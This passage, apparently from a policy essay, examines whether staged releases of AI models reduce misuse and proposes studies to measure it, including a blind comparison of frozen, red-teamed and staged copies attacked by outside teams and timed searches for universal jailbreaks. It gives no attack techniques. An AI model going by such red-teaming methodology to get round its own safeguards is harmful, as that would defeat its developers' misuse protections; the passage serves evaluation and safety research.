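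Companies also control much of the published evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. The Institute's results on GPT-5.6's safeguards appear in OpenAI's own system card. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these unflattering results, but readers can't tell what either organisation left out. Companies also have more reason to describe a preview that revealed problems they then fixed than one that revealed none.

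Measuring a staged rollout's effect on exposure would require the number of successful misuse attempts before and after wide release, and an estimate of the number under an immediate release. Even complete jailbreak reports wouldn't provide these figures. The DALL-E 2 rollout comes closest to providing the first of them, but only for the violations that OpenAI detected.

### A study that could answer the question

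Companies that make ordinary software often send an update to a randomly chosen 1% of users first, compare their crash rate with everyone else's, and stop the rollout if it is higher. Because the users are chosen at random, the two groups should differ only in which version they have.

If the old version crashes in one of every 1,000 sessions and the new one in two of every 1,000, the company needs about 23,500 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If misuse succeeds in one of every 100,000 requests, the same chance of detecting a doubling requires about 2.35 million requests in each group. A popular model receives that many quickly. Counting the successes is harder than getting enough requests, because somebody has to find each successful misuse in the logs, whereas a program can report its own crashes.

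Giving early access to randomly chosen users would give a developer a much better estimate of ordinary misuse than giving it to vetted partners. But it wouldn't measure the main benefit of staging, because when an early user's jailbreak leads to a repair, the people still waiting get the repair too, so there is no comparison group without it.

A developer could create that comparison by keeping three copies of the system with different safeguards.

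| Copy | What the developer changes during the stage |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing |
| Red-teamed | Fixes weaknesses that red-teamers find |
| Staged | Makes the same fixes, plus fixes based on what early users do |

At the end of the stage, independent teams would attack all three copies for the same number of hours without knowing which was which. The difference between the frozen and red-teamed copies would measure the value of extra time and testing, which a developer could also get by delaying the release. The difference between the red-teamed and staged copies would measure what early access added. Only the testers would use the two weaker copies, so the study wouldn't put the public at greater risk.

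Such a study is feasible. Suppose a team needs an average of seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one copy and 14 for another, with a constant chance of success in each hour. About 33 successful attacks on each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing two copies would take about 700 hours, fewer than went into the bug bounty for Fable 5, and a third copy would add a few hundred more. Each copy would need fresh teams, because a team that has broken one copy will break the next one faster. If the safeguards were so strong that most teams failed, the study would need more hours or have to count narrower jailbreaks.

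Comparing the three copies would show how much harder the system had become to break, but not how much misuse followed. To measure that, the developer would need to keep collecting data after wide release. It could check a random sample of requests each week for misuse that the safeguards missed, and publish the results with the false-positive rate. It would also publish the time to first bypass at each level of severity and the time to fix, with an outsider confirming each repair. Before the stage begins, it should commit to publishing all of this, so that it can't drop the study if the results are embarrassing.

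A direct test of exposure would randomise whole releases, assigning each minor update to either immediate release or a two-week staged rollout. Both groups would need the same number of red-team hours, because staging could otherwise look better merely because the staged models got more testing. Suppose a universal jailbreak becomes public within a month of 60% of immediate releases and 30% of staged ones. Detecting that difference would take about 40 releases of each kind. If several companies together contributed 20 suitable updates a year, the trial would last four years, and both models and attacks would have changed a great deal by the end. Randomising a model that might help someone make a biological weapon would also be irresponsible, so the trial would cover only minor updates, which have the least to gain from staging.

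The three-copy study avoids most of these problems because it needs only one release. A developer could start with just the frozen copy and the final version, and have the same number of outside teams attack each. If Google kept a copy of the safeguards from Gemini 4 Argon's restricted launch, it could measure how much its promised improvements helped.
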